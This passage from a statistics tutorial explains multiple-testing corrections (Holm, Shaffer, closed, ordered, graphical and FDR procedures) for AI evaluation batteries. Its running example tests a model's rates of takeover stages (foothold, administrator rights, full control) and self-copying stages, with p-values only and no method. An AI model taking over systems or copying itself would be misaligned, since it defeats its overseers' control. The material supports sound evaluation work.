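Shaffer also gives a sharper version that accounts for which null hypotheses have been rejected, not just how many. Donoghue, in *Implementing Shaffer's multiple comparison procedure for a large number of groups*, illustrates the difference with seven groups. After the evaluator rejects the equality of groups 3 and 7, the largest possible number of true equalities drops from 21 to 15, because six groups may still be equal. If the next rejection separates groups 3 and 5, group 3 may be the only one that differs, and the number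 stays at 15. If it separates groups 1 and 4 instead, one differing group can't explain both rejections, and at most 11 equalities can be true. The simpler version uses 15 in either case.

Neither version relaxes the first step, so if the smallest of the three p-values had been 0.020, Shaffer's procedure would have found no differences, just like Holm's. An evaluator can avoid this by first running a joint test of whether all the models are equal. If it rejects at 5%, the evaluator concludes that at least one equality is false and can skip the strictest threshold. With three models, all three comparisons are then tested at 5%, while with four they are tested at 0.05/3 until further rejections lower the divisor. Analysts sometimes drop all correction after a significant joint test, which is safe for three models but not for four. Suppose three models are equal and the fourth is far ahead.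 The joint test will almost certainly reject, which leaves three true equalities tested at 5% each. With separate samples of equal size, the chance of falsely finding at least one difference is then about 12%.

Shaffer's counting requires that any two of the equalities imply the third. This holds for accuracies on the same set of questions. It can fail when the evaluator compares each pair only on the questions that both models answered, because the three equalities then concern three different sets of questions. It can also fail for head-to-head preferences, where a judge may favour X over Y while being evenly split between X and Z and between Y and Z. Then, after correctly rejecting X = Y, Shaffer's procedure tests two true nulls at 5% each, and the familywise error rate can approach 10%.

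Shaffer's method gains nothing over Holm's on the reference battery. After the evaluator flags the foothold, the other five nulls can still all be true, since a model may gain footholds often without doing anything else often. After the evaluator flags administrator rights, the remaining four can also all be true. Shaffer's divisors are 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the same as Holm's, and the result is still two flags, even though the implications cut the possible combinations from 64 to 16.

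### Redundant nulls

In the reference battery, the foothold's null implies the other two takeover nulls, so all three are true exactly when the foothold's null is true. In any nested chain, an intersection of nulls equals the smallest null in it. A Bonferroni test of the whole takeover chain compares the smallest of three p-values with α/3, but the hypothesis concerns only the foothold rate and could be tested with A1's p-value at the full α.

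Goeman and colleagues make it a rule of closed testing that intersections which are the same hypothesis must have the same local test. Ignoring the rule can produce a contradiction, which Westfall illustrates with three measurements of −2, 0 and 2, each with a standard error of 1. The two neighbouring pairs each have a p-value of 0.157, and the outer pair has 0.0047. Fisher's test rejects the intersection of all three equalities but not the intersection of the two neighbouring ones, which has an adjusted p-value of 0.125. Yet these are the same hypothesis, because if both neighbouring pairs are equal, all three means are equal. If the analyst treats them as one hypothesis, it is rejected, and the analyst can conclude that at least one neighbouring pair differs.

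For the reference battery, the 63 intersections reduce to 15 distinct ones. Each consists of one null from the takeover chain, one from the self-copying chain, or one from each. The evaluator tests a single null at 0.05, without correction. A pair needs a Bonferroni correction for two tests, so its smaller p-value must be at most 0.025. Each cell in the table shows the p-value that is compared with the threshold.

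| | No takeover null | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No self-copying null | – | 0.0032 | 0.0094 | 0.0245 |
| B1 | 0.0245 | 0.0032 | 0.0094 | 0.0245 |
| B2 | 0.0579 (not rejected) | 0.0032 | 0.0094 | 0.0245 |
| B3 | 0.1221 (not rejected) | 0.0032 | 0.0094 | 0.0245 |

To flag full control, the evaluator has to reject every intersection that implies its null, which means all the cells under A1, A2 and A3. They all fall. The server stage B1 needs only the cells in its own row, and those fall too. B2 on its own survives, and so does B3. The closed test therefore flags four stages: A1, A2, A3 and B1. These are the same four that uncorrected testing flags, but now the familywise error rate is at most 5%. (Testing the stages of each chain in order gives the same result without listing any intersections.)

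Holm's procedure stopped at the intersection of A3, B1, B2 and B3 because it counts four nulls there and compares the smallest p-value, 0.0245, with 0.05/4 = 0.0125. But B1's null implies those of B2 and B3, so this intersection is the same as that of A3 and B1 alone, and the threshold rises to 0.05/2 = 0.025. The p-value is just below it. The adjusted p-values of A3 and B1 are both 0.049, and with nine takeovers instead of ten, the evaluator could not have flagged full control.

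A mistaken implication does less damage here than in Shaffer's counting. The closed test flags a stage only if it also rejects the nulls of all the earlier stages in the chain. It therefore can't make a false flag in a chain without rejecting the earliest true null in it, so the familywise error rate stays at 5% even if a shortcut lets the model skip the foothold. However, the test loses power. If a model often takes control through the shortcut but rarely gains a foothold, the evaluator will usually miss the control failure, because the test must also reject the foothold's null to flag it.

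### The sequential rejection principle

Holm's and Shaffer's procedures both work in steps, and each rejection changes the thresholds for the remaining nulls. Goeman and Solari (2010) show in *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* that any such procedure controls the FWER if it meets two conditions. In the notation used here, R is the set of nulls rejected so far, and α_H(R) is the threshold that then applies to the null H.

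The monotonicity condition requires that more rejections never make a threshold stricter:

α_H(R) ≤ α_H(S) whenever S contains R and H is not in S.

The single-step condition concerns one critical situation, in which the procedure has rejected all the false nulls and none of the true ones. Let F be the set of false nulls. Then

P(p_H ≤ α_H(F) for at least one true H) ≤ α.

These conditions suffice by induction. With probability at least 1 − α, no true null has a p-value below its threshold in the critical situation. Suppose this holds. The procedure starts with no rejections. As long as it has rejected only false nulls, its rejections form a subset of F, so by monotonicity the thresholds for the true nulls are no looser than in the critical situation. The next step therefore rejects no true null, and neither does any later step.

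Holm's procedure passes both checks. Its threshold is α divided by the number of nulls not yet rejected, so the threshold can only rise as more nulls are rejected. In the critical situation, only the m₀ true nulls remain and each is tested at α/m₀, so by the union bound the probability of rejecting any of them is at most α. Shaffer's sharper version divides α by the largest number of nulls that can all be true given the rejections so far, and in the critical situation this number is also m₀.

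Implications matter because the single-step condition applies only to sets of nulls that could be exactly the false ones. In the three-model example, X = Y cannot be the only false equality, so when the procedure has rejected only X = Y, monotonicity alone limits the thresholds. The threshold for X = Z may then be as high as it would be if Y = Z had also been rejected, which is 5%. This is Shaffer's result again, and the same reasoning works for any set of rejections that cannot be exactly the set of false nulls. Goeman and Solari show that a procedure which does not use this freedom can be improved without losing error control.

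An evaluator who designs a scheme for a particular battery, perhaps one that gives more weight to full control, can use the two conditions as a checklist. Goeman and Solari require monotonicity even between sets of rejections that could never occur in the same analysis. They give a counterexample to the weaker condition, which requires thresholds to loosen only along the path that the procedure actually takes.

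The 2010 paper suggested a possible gain in power over closed testing, because each later test may assume that the earlier rejections were correct. Goeman and colleagues nevertheless describe the two principles as equivalent. These views are compatible because, for any procedure that controls the FWER, some closed test with suitably chosen local tests rejects at least as much.

### The cost of listing combinations

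The number of intersections doubles with every added null, so a battery of forty unrelated tests has about 1.1 trillion. *Too Many, Too Improbable* (2021), a paper on tests of joint hypotheses, observes that full closed testing is often infeasible even when the number of nulls is only slightly large. For particular local tests, shortcuts like Holm's avoid enumerating the intersections. The paper describes one for a test that multiplies only the p-values below a cut-off, which reduces the work from the order of 2^m to the order of m². Working downwards from the largest intersection also reduces the work because, as Goeman and Solari point out, an intersection needs a test only after all those that imply it have been rejected.

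Implications reduce the number of combinations of nulls but make shortcuts harder to find. *Rejoinder to "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"* (2012) proposes a general solution in which the local test automatically rejects every set of nulls that cannot be exactly the set of true ones. It adds that good shortcuts for particular families may still be hard to find.

Bergmann and Hommel (1988) had already built a procedure on much the same idea in *Improvements of General Multiple Test Procedures for Redundant Systems of Hypotheses*. It uses exhaustive sets, which are sets of nulls that could all be true while every other null is false. The analyst applies the Bonferroni test to every exhaustive set, keeps all the nulls in any set the test does not reject, and rejects the rest. For three models, the exhaustive sets are all three equalities together and each equality alone. The procedure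 never tests a set of two, because if two of the equalities hold, the third must hold as well.

On the reference battery, the Bergmann–Hommel procedure still flags only two stages. One of the 15 exhaustive sets contains A3, B1, B2 and B3, since a model can have only the failures A1 and A2. The Bonferroni test divides α by all four nulls in this set, so it does not reject the set, as with Holm's procedure. Discarding impossible sets therefore does not help in a nested chain unless the local test also leaves out the redundant nulls.

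For comparisons between models the procedure is powerful, but the number of exhaustive sets grows quickly with the number of models. García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"*, count 21,146 for nine models. Without the implications there would be about 69 billion. A present-day computer can easily handle the 4.2 million sets for twelve models, but a leaderboard of twenty models has about 52 trillion, too many to list.

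Shaffer's sharper version has a milder form of the same problem, because at each step the analyst has to find the largest number of equalities that could all be true given the earlier rejections. Donoghue developed an algorithm for this and applied it to comparisons of 11 clustering methods and of reading scores in 44 American states. Bonferroni rejects 43 of the 55 pairwise equalities among the 11 methods. At most eight of the remaining 12 can be true together, so the next p-value has to meet α/8, compared with α/12 under Holm's procedure and α/55 under Bonferroni. Like Holm's procedure, Shaffer's sharper version assumes nothing about how the test results depend on one another. The simpler version needs only the recursive formula and is easy to compute for any number of models likely to appear in an evaluation.

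### Early use in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers took up some of these methods well before large language models. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, complained that the field had "all but ignored" the question of how to test several algorithms on several data sets. He recommended ranking the algorithms on each data set, testing whether their average ranks differ, and then making individual comparisons. He described Holm's procedure and related methods for comparing one new algorithm with several existing ones, and the Nemenyi test for comparing every algorithm with every other. The Nemenyi test applies a plain Bonferroni correction to the differences in rank.

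García and Herrera considered the Nemenyi test too weak and proposed the procedures that exploit implications. Their worked example compares five classifiers on thirty data sets, which gives ten pairs. For k classifiers and N data sets, the standard error of a difference between two average ranks is √(k(k + 1)/(6N)), which is 0.408 here. All four procedures used the same ten p-values.

| Procedure | Differences found, out of 10 | Uses implications |
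|---|---|---|
| Nemenyi (Bonferroni) | 4 | no |
| Holm | 5 | no |
| Shaffer, simpler version | 6 | yes |
| Bergmann–Hommel | 8 | yes |

The eight differences found by the Bergmann–Hommel procedure sort the classifiers into three tiers. The decision-tree program C4.5 and naive Bayes are at the top, a nearest-neighbour method and the rule learner CN2 are in the middle, and a kernel method is at the bottom. The two equalities that the procedure does not reject are those within the top and middle tiers. Four or five differences are too few to divide the classifiers this cleanly.

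Doubling the number of findings is an unusually good result, and it depends on several p-values falling in the narrow range where the procedures give different results. At the sixth comparison, for instance, Holm's threshold is 0.0100 and Shaffer's is 0.0125, so the extra difference Shaffer's procedure found must have had a p-value between the two.

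## Testing in order, along chains, trees and graphs

The closed test of the reference battery went through 15 intersections to reach its four flags. An evaluator can reach the same four flags by testing the stages of each chain in order, without listing any intersections. Related procedures work on trees of hazard categories and on graphs in which a failure has several prerequisites.

### Fixed-sequence testing

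Before seeing the data, the evaluator puts the nulls in order, usually starting with the failure that should be easiest to show. The evaluator then tests them one at a time, each at the full level α, and stops at the first null that is not rejected. No later null can be rejected.

Each test uses the full 5% level, but the familywise error rate is still at most 5%. *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) gives a short proof. If every null is false, no rejection can be an error. Otherwise, let H* be the first true null in the order. Rejecting the nulls before H* is correct, and the procedure tests the nulls after H* only if it rejects H*. Any false rejection therefore requires a false rejection of H*, which has probability at most 5%.

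The proof doesn't require the nulls to imply one another or the tests to be independent. An evaluator can guess at the order, and a bad guess only reduces power, but the evaluator has to choose the order before seeing the data. Suppose an evaluator instead sorts six p-values from smallest to largest and uses that as the sequence. If the tests are independent and the model has none of the failures, the first p-value is below 5% up to 26.5% of the time, the same as with no correction.

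*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) adds that the procedure's error rate equals the probability of rejecting H*, so it reaches the allowed limit, while Bonferroni's is typically well below it. This is strictly true only if the procedure always reaches H*. If earlier tests sometimes stop it first, the error rate is lower.

### The reference battery in order

The reference battery has two chains, and neither comes before the other. The evaluator splits the 5% equally between them and tests each chain's stages in order at 2.5%. If the evaluator flags every stage of one chain, that chain's 2.5% passes to the other.

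| Test | p-value | Level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 Foothold | 0.0032 | 0.025 | flag |
| A2 Administrator rights | 0.0094 | 0.025 | flag |
| A3 Full control | 0.0245 | 0.025 | flag |
| B1 Server | 0.0245 | 0.025 | flag |
| B2 Copy made | 0.0579 | 0.025, then 0.05 | – |
| B3 Copy kept running | 0.1221 | not reached | – |

The takeover chain is complete, so B2 is retested at 0.05 and narrowly misses. The procedure therefore raises four flags, compared with two for Holm's procedure, and the familywise error rate is still at most 5%. If both chains contain true nulls, the first false rejection must be of the first true null in one of the chains, and each of those rejections has a probability of at most 0.025. If the takeover chain contains no true null, only the self-copying chain can produce an error, so it can safely be tested at the full 0.05.

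Splitting the 5% between chains did not raise the number of successes required here, because that number must be whole. The p-value falls from 0.0579 at nine successes to 0.0245 at ten, so levels of 0.05 and 0.025 both require ten. Bonferroni requires twelve. With three chains, each would have a level of 0.0167 and require eleven.

Testing in order never blocks a stage in this battery either, because the stages of a chain share their runs. This advantage disappears when an evaluator measures the stages separately.

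The evaluator could also have tested all six stages in a single sequence, A1 to A3 and then B1 to B3, each at the 0.05 level. The flags would have been the same. But with nine takeovers instead of ten, the single sequence would have stopped at A3 without testing the server stage, which the two chains would still have flagged.

### Trees of hazard categories

Hazard categories usually form a tree, with a broad domain at the top and narrow subcategories, called leaves, at the bottom. Suppose each category's null is the intersection of the nulls below it, so that a category fails if anything in it fails. Meinshausen proposed a procedure for such trees in 2008, which Goeman and Solari describe and improve. It tests the top null at α and goes on to the branches below a null only after rejecting it. The level for a null H is

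α · (number of leaves under H) / (number of leaves in the tree),

where a leaf counts as one. The nulls awaiting a test at any moment have no leaves in common, so their levels add up to at most α, and the union bound does the rest.

In an invented example, the domain cybercrime has two categories, fraud and malware. Fraud contains phishing and fake invoices, and malware contains ransomware and spyware. The evaluator tests the domain at 0.05 and rejects it (p = 0.004), then tests the two categories at 0.025 each and rejects fraud (p = 0.012) but not malware (p = 0.20). The evaluator then tests the two subcategories of fraud at 0.0125 each and rejects phishing (p = 0.010) but not fake invoices (p = 0.018).

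The basic procedure stops there and leaves phishing's share of the level unused. Goeman and Solari divide by the number of leaves not yet rejected, which is now three, so fake invoices gets 0.0167 and malware gets 0.0333. The inheritance procedure, which Goeman and Finos published in 2012, passes the level of a rejected leaf to its closest relatives first, so fake invoices gets all of phishing's share. If the evaluator flags fake invoices as well, the whole 0.05 moves to malware.

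Meinshausen's own improvement uses the fact that if fraud as a whole is a failure, at least one of its two subcategories is too. At most one of the two subcategory nulls can then be true, so each can be tested at level 0.025 from the start.

| Version | Level for fake invoices after phishing | Result (p = 0.018) |
|---|---|---|
| Meinshausen, basic | 0.0125 | – |
| Level shared among all remaining leaves | 0.0167 | – |
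| Inheritance | 0.025 | flag |
| Meinshausen, with the implication | 0.025 | flag |

Goeman and Solari extend this last argument to trees of any shape. For example, if a domain has four subcategories directly beneath it, correctly rejecting the domain's null means that at most three of the subcategory nulls are true, so each subcategory can be tested at α/3 instead of α/4.

In a tree, the evaluator can test the lower levels only if the test at the top rejects. The top test could use the domain's average failure rate over all its prompts, which is valid but weak when the failures are concentrated in one place. In the earlier example, where a category's average of 4.8% hides one bad subcategory, the top test would almost never reject, so the evaluator would rarely get to test the subcategory that fails. A tree suits a domain whose subcategories tend to fail together.

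### Failures with several parents

A subcategory can belong to two categories. For example, disabling a hospital's computers is both a cyberattack and an attack on health care. The nulls then form a directed acyclic graph, a set of points joined by arrows that never lead back to their start. Meijer and Goeman published a method for such graphs in 2015, and Loper and colleagues described the version that tests a null only after rejecting all of its parents.

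The evaluator splits the significance level equally among the unrejected leaves, then divides each leaf's share equally among its unrejected parents. This continues up the graph until all the shares are at nulls with no unrejected parents. The evaluator tests each of these nulls at its share of the level and repeats the calculation after every rejection. The shares always add up to the full level, so the union bound applies at each step.

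Suppose the cyber category also contains password theft, and the health-care category also contains tampering with medicines. Each of the three leaves gets a third of 0.05, or about 0.0167. The evaluator splits the hospital attack's share equally between the two categories, which gives each category 0.025. If the evaluator rejects the cyber category's null, password theft keeps its share of 0.0167. The hospital attack still has one unrejected parent, so its whole share now goes to the health-care category, raising that category's total to 0.0333.

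On the reference battery, this method reproduces the ordered analysis exactly. A1 and B1 each receive half of the level from the two leaves, A3 and B3. Each half moves down its chain as the evaluator flags each stage, and once A3 has been flagged, the self-copying chain gets the full level.

An evaluator can start testing at a middle level of the graph. The focus-level method, which Goeman and Mansmann (2008) designed for a graph of gene functions, applies Holm's procedure at a middle level that the analyst chooses in advance, and closed testing below it. Rejecting a hypothesis also rejects its parents by implication. Starting in the middle helps when the broad categories are too diluted to test well and the narrow ones have too little data.

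### Moving level along weighted arrows

The most flexible of these methods is the graphical one that Bretz and three colleagues published in 2009. The evaluator gives each null i a starting level α_i, with a total of α, and draws weighted arrows between the nulls. The weight g_ij is the share of i's level that passes to j if the evaluator rejects i, and the weights leaving any null add up to at most 1. Angelopoulos and colleagues state the update rule. After rejecting i, the evaluator removes it and sets, for all remaining nulls j and k,

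α_j ← α_j + α_i · g_ij

g_kj ← (g_kj + g_ki · g_ij) / (1 − g_ki · g_ik).

The first line passes i's level along its arrows. The second redirects the arrows that pointed to i so that they point where i's own arrows led, and its denominator rescales the weights to account for any share that would return to the hypothesis it came from.

This example uses only A1, A2 and B1 from the reference battery. A1 and B1 start with a level of 0.025 each, and A2 starts with 0. When a hypothesis is rejected, its level goes to the others. A1's is split equally between A2 and B1, all of A2's goes to B1, and all of B1's goes to A1. The evaluator first rejects A1 (p = 0.0032), which raises A2 to 0.0125 and B1 to 0.0375. The new weight from B1 to A2 is (0 + 1 · ½)/(1 − 1 · ½) = 1. B1's level would have gone to A1, which would have sent half to A2 and half back to B1. With A1 removed, all of it goes to A2. The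 evaluator then rejects A2 (p = 0.0094, below 0.0125), which raises B1 to 0.05, and rejects B1 as well (p = 0.0245).

Such graphs include the fixed sequence as a special case, in which all the level starts at the first null and every arrow has weight 1. *Gain-function optimisation of graphical multiple testing procedures for confirmatory clinical trials* (2026) explains that these graphical procedures are shortcuts for closed tests with weighted Bonferroni local tests, so they control the familywise error rate however the results depend on one another. An analyst can therefore use a simulated trial to help choose the weights. If the simulation's model is wrong, the weights may be poor, but the procedure still controls the error rate.

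Goeman and Solari point out that these graphs cannot use logical relations between the nulls. The arrows can follow an implication, as they do along a chain, but they cannot raise a test's level on the grounds that some combination of nulls is impossible. In the earlier comparison of three models, for example, the graph version of Holm's procedure misses the two extra differences that Shaffer's procedure finds.

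### Gatekeeping between groups of tests

Analysts of clinical trials often divide outcomes into a primary and a secondary family, and test the secondary family only if the primary results are good enough. *A Graphical Framework for Testing Hierarchically Structured Hypothesis Families* (Qiu, Yu and Guo, 2026) distinguishes two main kinds of gatekeeping. In serial gatekeeping, the analyst must reject every null hypothesis in one family before testing the next, while in parallel gatekeeping a single rejection is enough. An AI evaluator might put tests for failures that would stop a release in the first family and more descriptive tests in the second.

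Parallel gatekeeping has to ration the level. Suppose the first family has two nulls and the evaluator has rejected one. Bonferroni tests the other at 0.025 and, if it is not significant, passes 0.025 to the next family. Holm's procedure would test it at 0.05 but would then have nothing to pass on. The truncated Holm procedure is a compromise. It compares the i-th smallest of m p-values with

(γ/(m − i + 1) + (1 − γ)/m) · α,

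where γ runs from 0 (Bonferroni) to 1 (Holm). With γ = ½, the second null gets 0.0375, and a non-rejection leaves 0.0125 for the next family.

Gatekeeping can follow the chains of the reference battery only roughly. Suppose the first family contains the two opening stages, A1 and B1, and the second contains the four later stages. Both opening stages are flagged at 0.025, so the second family is tested at the full 0.05. In that family, Holm's procedure flags A2 (p = 0.0094, threshold 0.0125) but not A3 (p = 0.0245, threshold 0.0167), because it treats the four later stages as unrelated. This gives three flags in total, one fewer than with the ordered chains.

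Qiu and colleagues also propose a graph with one point per family, which is easier to read than one with a point for every null hypothesis. They warn that such a graph does not by itself define a procedure. The same graph can represent serial or parallel gatekeeping, depending on the tests within each family and the rule for passing on unused significance level. An evaluator who publishes only the graph has therefore not fully specified the analysis.

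### When an early test blocks the rest

A serious weakness of testing in order is that a single underpowered test near the start can block everything after it. Suppose an evaluator measures the three takeover stages on separate sets of 50 runs, and the model's true rate is 20% on each. Each test has a 56% chance of reaching ten successes. The evaluator can flag full control only if all three do, which happens 17% of the time. A plain Bonferroni correction for six tests would flag full control 29% of the time, because it doesn't require the earlier stages to pass their tests first.

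The loss can be obvious in a single report. Suppose an evaluator measures the two stages of a chain on separate items and gets p-values of 0.040 for the first and 0.001 for the second. Testing stops at the first stage because 0.040 is above the chain's level of 0.025, so the evaluator flags neither stage, although the evidence for the second is very strong.

The implication can solve this problem because evidence against the second null is also evidence against the first. If the first null is true, so is the second, and each p-value is at most u/2 with probability at most u/2. By the union bound, the smaller of the two is then at most u/2 with probability at most u, so 2 × min(p₁, p₂) is a valid p-value for the first null. Here it equals 0.002, so the procedure rejects the first null and then the second.

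The fallback procedure, which Goeman and Solari credit to Wiens and Dmitrienko, gives the same result by reserving some of the level for later nulls, whether or not the earlier ones are rejected. If the evaluator reserves 0.0125 for the second stage, that stage's p-value of 0.001 is low enough to flag it. The evaluator can then flag the first stage too, because failure at the second stage implies failure at the first.

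Unlike the plain sequence, both remedies control error only if the implication holds. If a model takes full control in 30% of runs through a shortcut but rarely gains a foothold, the combined p-value would falsely flag the foothold about 92% of the time with 50 runs at the second stage. An evaluator who borrows evidence this way therefore has to be sure the implication holds.

### Smoothed p-values

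Loper and colleagues developed this borrowing into a general method, smoothed nested testing. It replaces each null's p-value with a combination of its own p-value and those of all the nulls below it in the graph, and runs an ordinary graph procedure on the results. The smoothed values depend on one another because they are computed from some of the same p-values, but the Meijer–Goeman method uses the union bound, so it requires only that each smoothed value be valid by itself.

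One way to combine two p-values is to double the smaller one. Fisher's method multiplies them, and if they are independent and their product is w, the combined value is w(1 − ln w). A third rule, which the paper calls conservative Stouffer smoothing, converts the p-values to normal scores, averages the scores, converts the average back to a p-value, and replaces any result of 0.5 or more with 1.

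| p-value for the first stage | Strong second stage (0.040 and 0.001) | Weak second stage (0.020 and 0.60) | Needed besides the implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsmoothed | 0.040 | 0.020 | nothing |
| Twice the minimum | 0.002 | 0.040 | nothing |
| Fisher | 0.0004 | 0.065 | independent p-values |
| Conservative Stouffer | 0.008 | 0.18 | jointly normal scores |

At a level of 0.025, all three kinds of smoothing flag the first stage when the evidence at the second is strong and fail to flag it when that evidence is weak. Smoothing does harm in the reference battery. Its stages share the same runs, so Fisher's method is not valid, and a later stage never has a smaller p-value than an earlier one. Multiplying the minimum p-value by the number of remaining stages keeps the takeover flags but raises the server stage's p-value from 0.0245 to 0.0735, so that stage is no longer flagged even at 0.05.

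Loper and colleagues simulated four kinds of graph: a deep tree, a wide tree, a two-layer graph of 100 roots and 100 leaves, and an hourglass of 30, 10 and 30 nodes. The effects were either equally strong throughout the graph or weakened towards the leaves. They ran each setting 100 times with independent tests. Fisher smoothing increased the power of the Meijer–Goeman method in every setting, and the error rate stayed within its target.

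On real data about yeast, smoothing produced 1.8 to 2.4 times as many discoveries. The graph had 36,881 nodes, one for each experiment that disabled one, two or three genes. Nobody knows which of the extra discoveries are true, so the yeast result is weaker evidence of power than the simulations. It does show that the gain also occurs on real data.

Smoothing did not always help in the simulations. In a five-layer graph where only the top layer contained false nulls, no smoothing worked best. With false nulls in the top two layers, it was best to combine each node with its direct children, and with three layers, to use all descendants. For an attack chain, this means that smoothing helps if the model gets far along the chain but reduces power if it usually fails after the first stage. The evaluator has to choose the kind of smoothing beforehand, because choosing it after seeing the same data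 invalidates the test. When Loper and colleagues made the null results correlated, the guarantee for Fisher smoothing sometimes failed. In one setting, the probability that more than 10% of the rejections were false was roughly double its target.

### Choosing settings for AI systems

Angelopoulos and colleagues used ordered testing to choose settings for machine-learning systems rather than to look for failures. Their method, Learn then Test, starts with a trained model and a list of candidate settings, such as how confident an image classifier must be before it reports a label. The null for each setting is that its error rate exceeds a limit, and rejecting the null certifies the setting. The tests can use any procedure that controls the familywise error rate. With high probability, all the certified settings meet the limit, so the user can choose among them using the same data.

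The order is often known in advance. A classifier that reports only its highest-scoring labels makes few false reports, so the strictest threshold is the easiest to certify, and testing moves from there to looser ones. In one of the paper's examples, with 1,001 thresholds and a permitted error probability of 10%, Bonferroni compares each p-value with about 0.0001, while the fixed sequence compares each with 0.1. The paper reports large gains in power over Bonferroni across its experiments. If the best starting point is unclear, the user can start at several places and divide the permitted error probability among them.

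For settings with two dimensions, Angelopoulos and colleagues used weighted graphs like those of Bretz. In an experiment that combined detecting unfamiliar images with a guarantee on the classifier's answers, the selected settings broke the limits in 10% of repetitions, exactly the permitted share. The paper's experiments used images and a survey of medical spending, and none involved language models.

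*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) reviews later versions. When settings have no natural order, Pareto testing uses half the data to discard any setting that is worse than another on every measure and to rank the rest. It then tests them in that order on the other half. A setting that has to meet several limits gets the largest of its p-values for those limits, since it is acceptable only if it meets all of them. In a simulated wireless network with two limits on delay, testing for one limit alone selected settings that broke the other in 83% or 87% of runs, depending on which limit was tested, while Pareto testing controlled both.

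Ordering the tests can improve on Bonferroni, but sometimes only a little. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) looks for policies that decide which of a language model's answers to accept while keeping errors below a target. Over 300 combinations of redrawn answers and data splits, Bonferroni never certified a policy at the main target. Two orders based on prices estimated without the calibration problems certified a policy in 23 and 22 of the 300 combinations. At a stricter target of 0.5%, no order certified any policy.

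Farzaneh and Simeone also test prompts along a graph. They had 100 candidate prompts for getting Llama 3 8B to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and a prompt was acceptable if its error rate was at most 20%. Longer prompts tend to be more reliable but take more compute to run. To build the graph, the method combined results on 1,000 examples with GPT-4 Turbo's judgements of which prompt in each pair was more likely to work. It then tested the prompts on another 1,000 examples, from the most promising to the least. Over 100 data splits, it consistently found shorter acceptable prompts than Learn then Test or Pareto testing did.

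The arrows in this graph represent expectations, not implications, since a short prompt can work where a longer one fails. The error guarantee holds even if these expectations are wrong, because the graph determines only the order of the tests. However, the 10% limit applies to the false discovery rate, so a few of the prompts the method certifies may be unreliable.

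## Controlling the share of false findings when failures are related

Closed testing and ordered testing limit the chance of raising even one false flag. An evaluator who can tolerate a few false flags can instead control the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of flags that are false. Implications between failures complicate the FDR because it depends on the total number of flags, and a single ability can produce several flags along a chain.

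### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

The Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th smallest with iα/m. It finds the largest i for which the p-value is at or below this threshold, then rejects the nulls with the i smallest p-values.

| Rank | Test | p-value | BH threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 Foothold | 0.0032 | 0.0083 | flag |
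| 2 | A2 Administrator rights | 0.0094 | 0.0167 | flag |
| 3 | A3 Full control | 0.0245 | 0.0250 | flag |
| 4 | B1 Server | 0.0245 | 0.0333 | flag |
| 5 | B2 Copy made | 0.0579 | 0.0417 | – |
| 6 | B3 Copy kept running | 0.1221 | 0.0500 | – |

On the reference battery, BH flags four stages. It finds the largest p-value that is at or below its own threshold, then flags that stage and every stage with a smaller p-value. If the p-value for administrator rights had been 0.020, above its threshold, BH would still have flagged that stage because the server stage, later in the list, meets its threshold.

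The thresholds come from an estimate of the share of flags that are false. If the evaluator flags every test with a p-value of at most t, true nulls produce at most m·t flags on average. Dividing m·t by the actual number of flags gives the estimate, and BH sets its cutoff at the largest p-value for which the estimate is at most α. At t = 0.0245 the estimate is 6 × 0.0245/4, or 3.7%, and at t = 0.0579 it is 6.9%.

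The guarantee requires independent tests or a form of positive dependence called PRDS, in which a larger p-value for a true null tends to go with larger p-values in the other tests. The reference battery satisfies PRDS if its runs are independent, because a batch with more footholds tends to have more takeovers.

### What an average share leaves open

An FDR of 5% means that the false share of flags averages 5% over many repetitions of the whole battery, but the share in a single report can be far from that. With four flags, it can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. A procedure has an FDR of 5% if it raises no false flags in 95 batteries out of 100 and only false flags in the other five.

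Controlling the FDR also guarantees nothing about a particular flag. Analysts often report BH-adjusted p-values, which give the lowest FDR level at which BH would reject each null. The adjusted value for the server stage is 0.037. If the other five tests had shown nothing, it would have been 0.147 with the same ten successes in 50 runs. Goeman (2026), in *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure*, warns that people often misread these values as properties of one hypothesis, although they always describe the hypothesis together with the rejected set.

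Padding a battery can therefore turn a doubtful result into a flag. Suppose one of six tests has a p-value of 0.04 and the other five have large p-values. The threshold for the smallest p-value is 0.0083, so BH flags nothing. The evaluator then adds twenty tests of things the model can obviously do, all with p-values near zero. The doubtful result now ranks 21st of 26, its threshold is 0.0404, and BH flags it. The false share is still small, since at least 20 of the 21 flags are correct, but the added tests provide no new information about the doubtful one.

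BH also doesn't guarantee coherence. If an evaluator measures the stages of a chain separately, BH can flag full control at p = 0.001 but not the foothold at p = 0.060. Adding the missing flags doesn't raise the error rate under familywise control, but it can raise the FDR. Suppose BH raises ten flags and only one is false, the flag for full control in a model that rarely gains even a foothold. Adding flags for the foothold and administrator rights makes twelve flags, three of them false, so the share of false flags rises from 10% to 25%.

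### Reporting only the most specific flags

Reporting only the furthest flagged stage of each chain can greatly increase the share of false findings. An evaluator might do this because a reader who knows that a model often takes full control doesn't need separate flags for the foothold and administrator rights.

Suppose BH flags all 20 stages of five four-stage attack chains, and one flag is false, so the false share is 5%. The false flag must be on the last stage of its chain, because if the null for an earlier stage were true, the nulls for all later stages would be true too. If the evaluator then keeps only the last stage of each chain, one of the five remaining flags is false, and the share rises to 20%.

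Katsevich and colleagues call this kind of selection "filtering" and illustrate it with a small tree in which the share of false findings doubles from one in six to one in three. In their simulations, BH followed by filtering failed to keep the FDR at its target. Filtering preserves familywise control, because if a list contains no false flags, neither does any part of it.

Keeping only the BH rejections with the smallest p-values can also break the FDR guarantee. Xu, Solari and colleagues (2026) note in *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* that a researcher no longer controls the FDR if they decide how many to keep after seeing the data.

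### Choosing the cutoff after filtering

Katsevich and colleagues propose a repair called Focused BH. The evaluator chooses the filter in advance and tries each p-value in the battery as a cutoff t. At each cutoff, the evaluator collects the nulls with p-values of at most t, applies the filter, and counts how many flags remain. The estimated false share is

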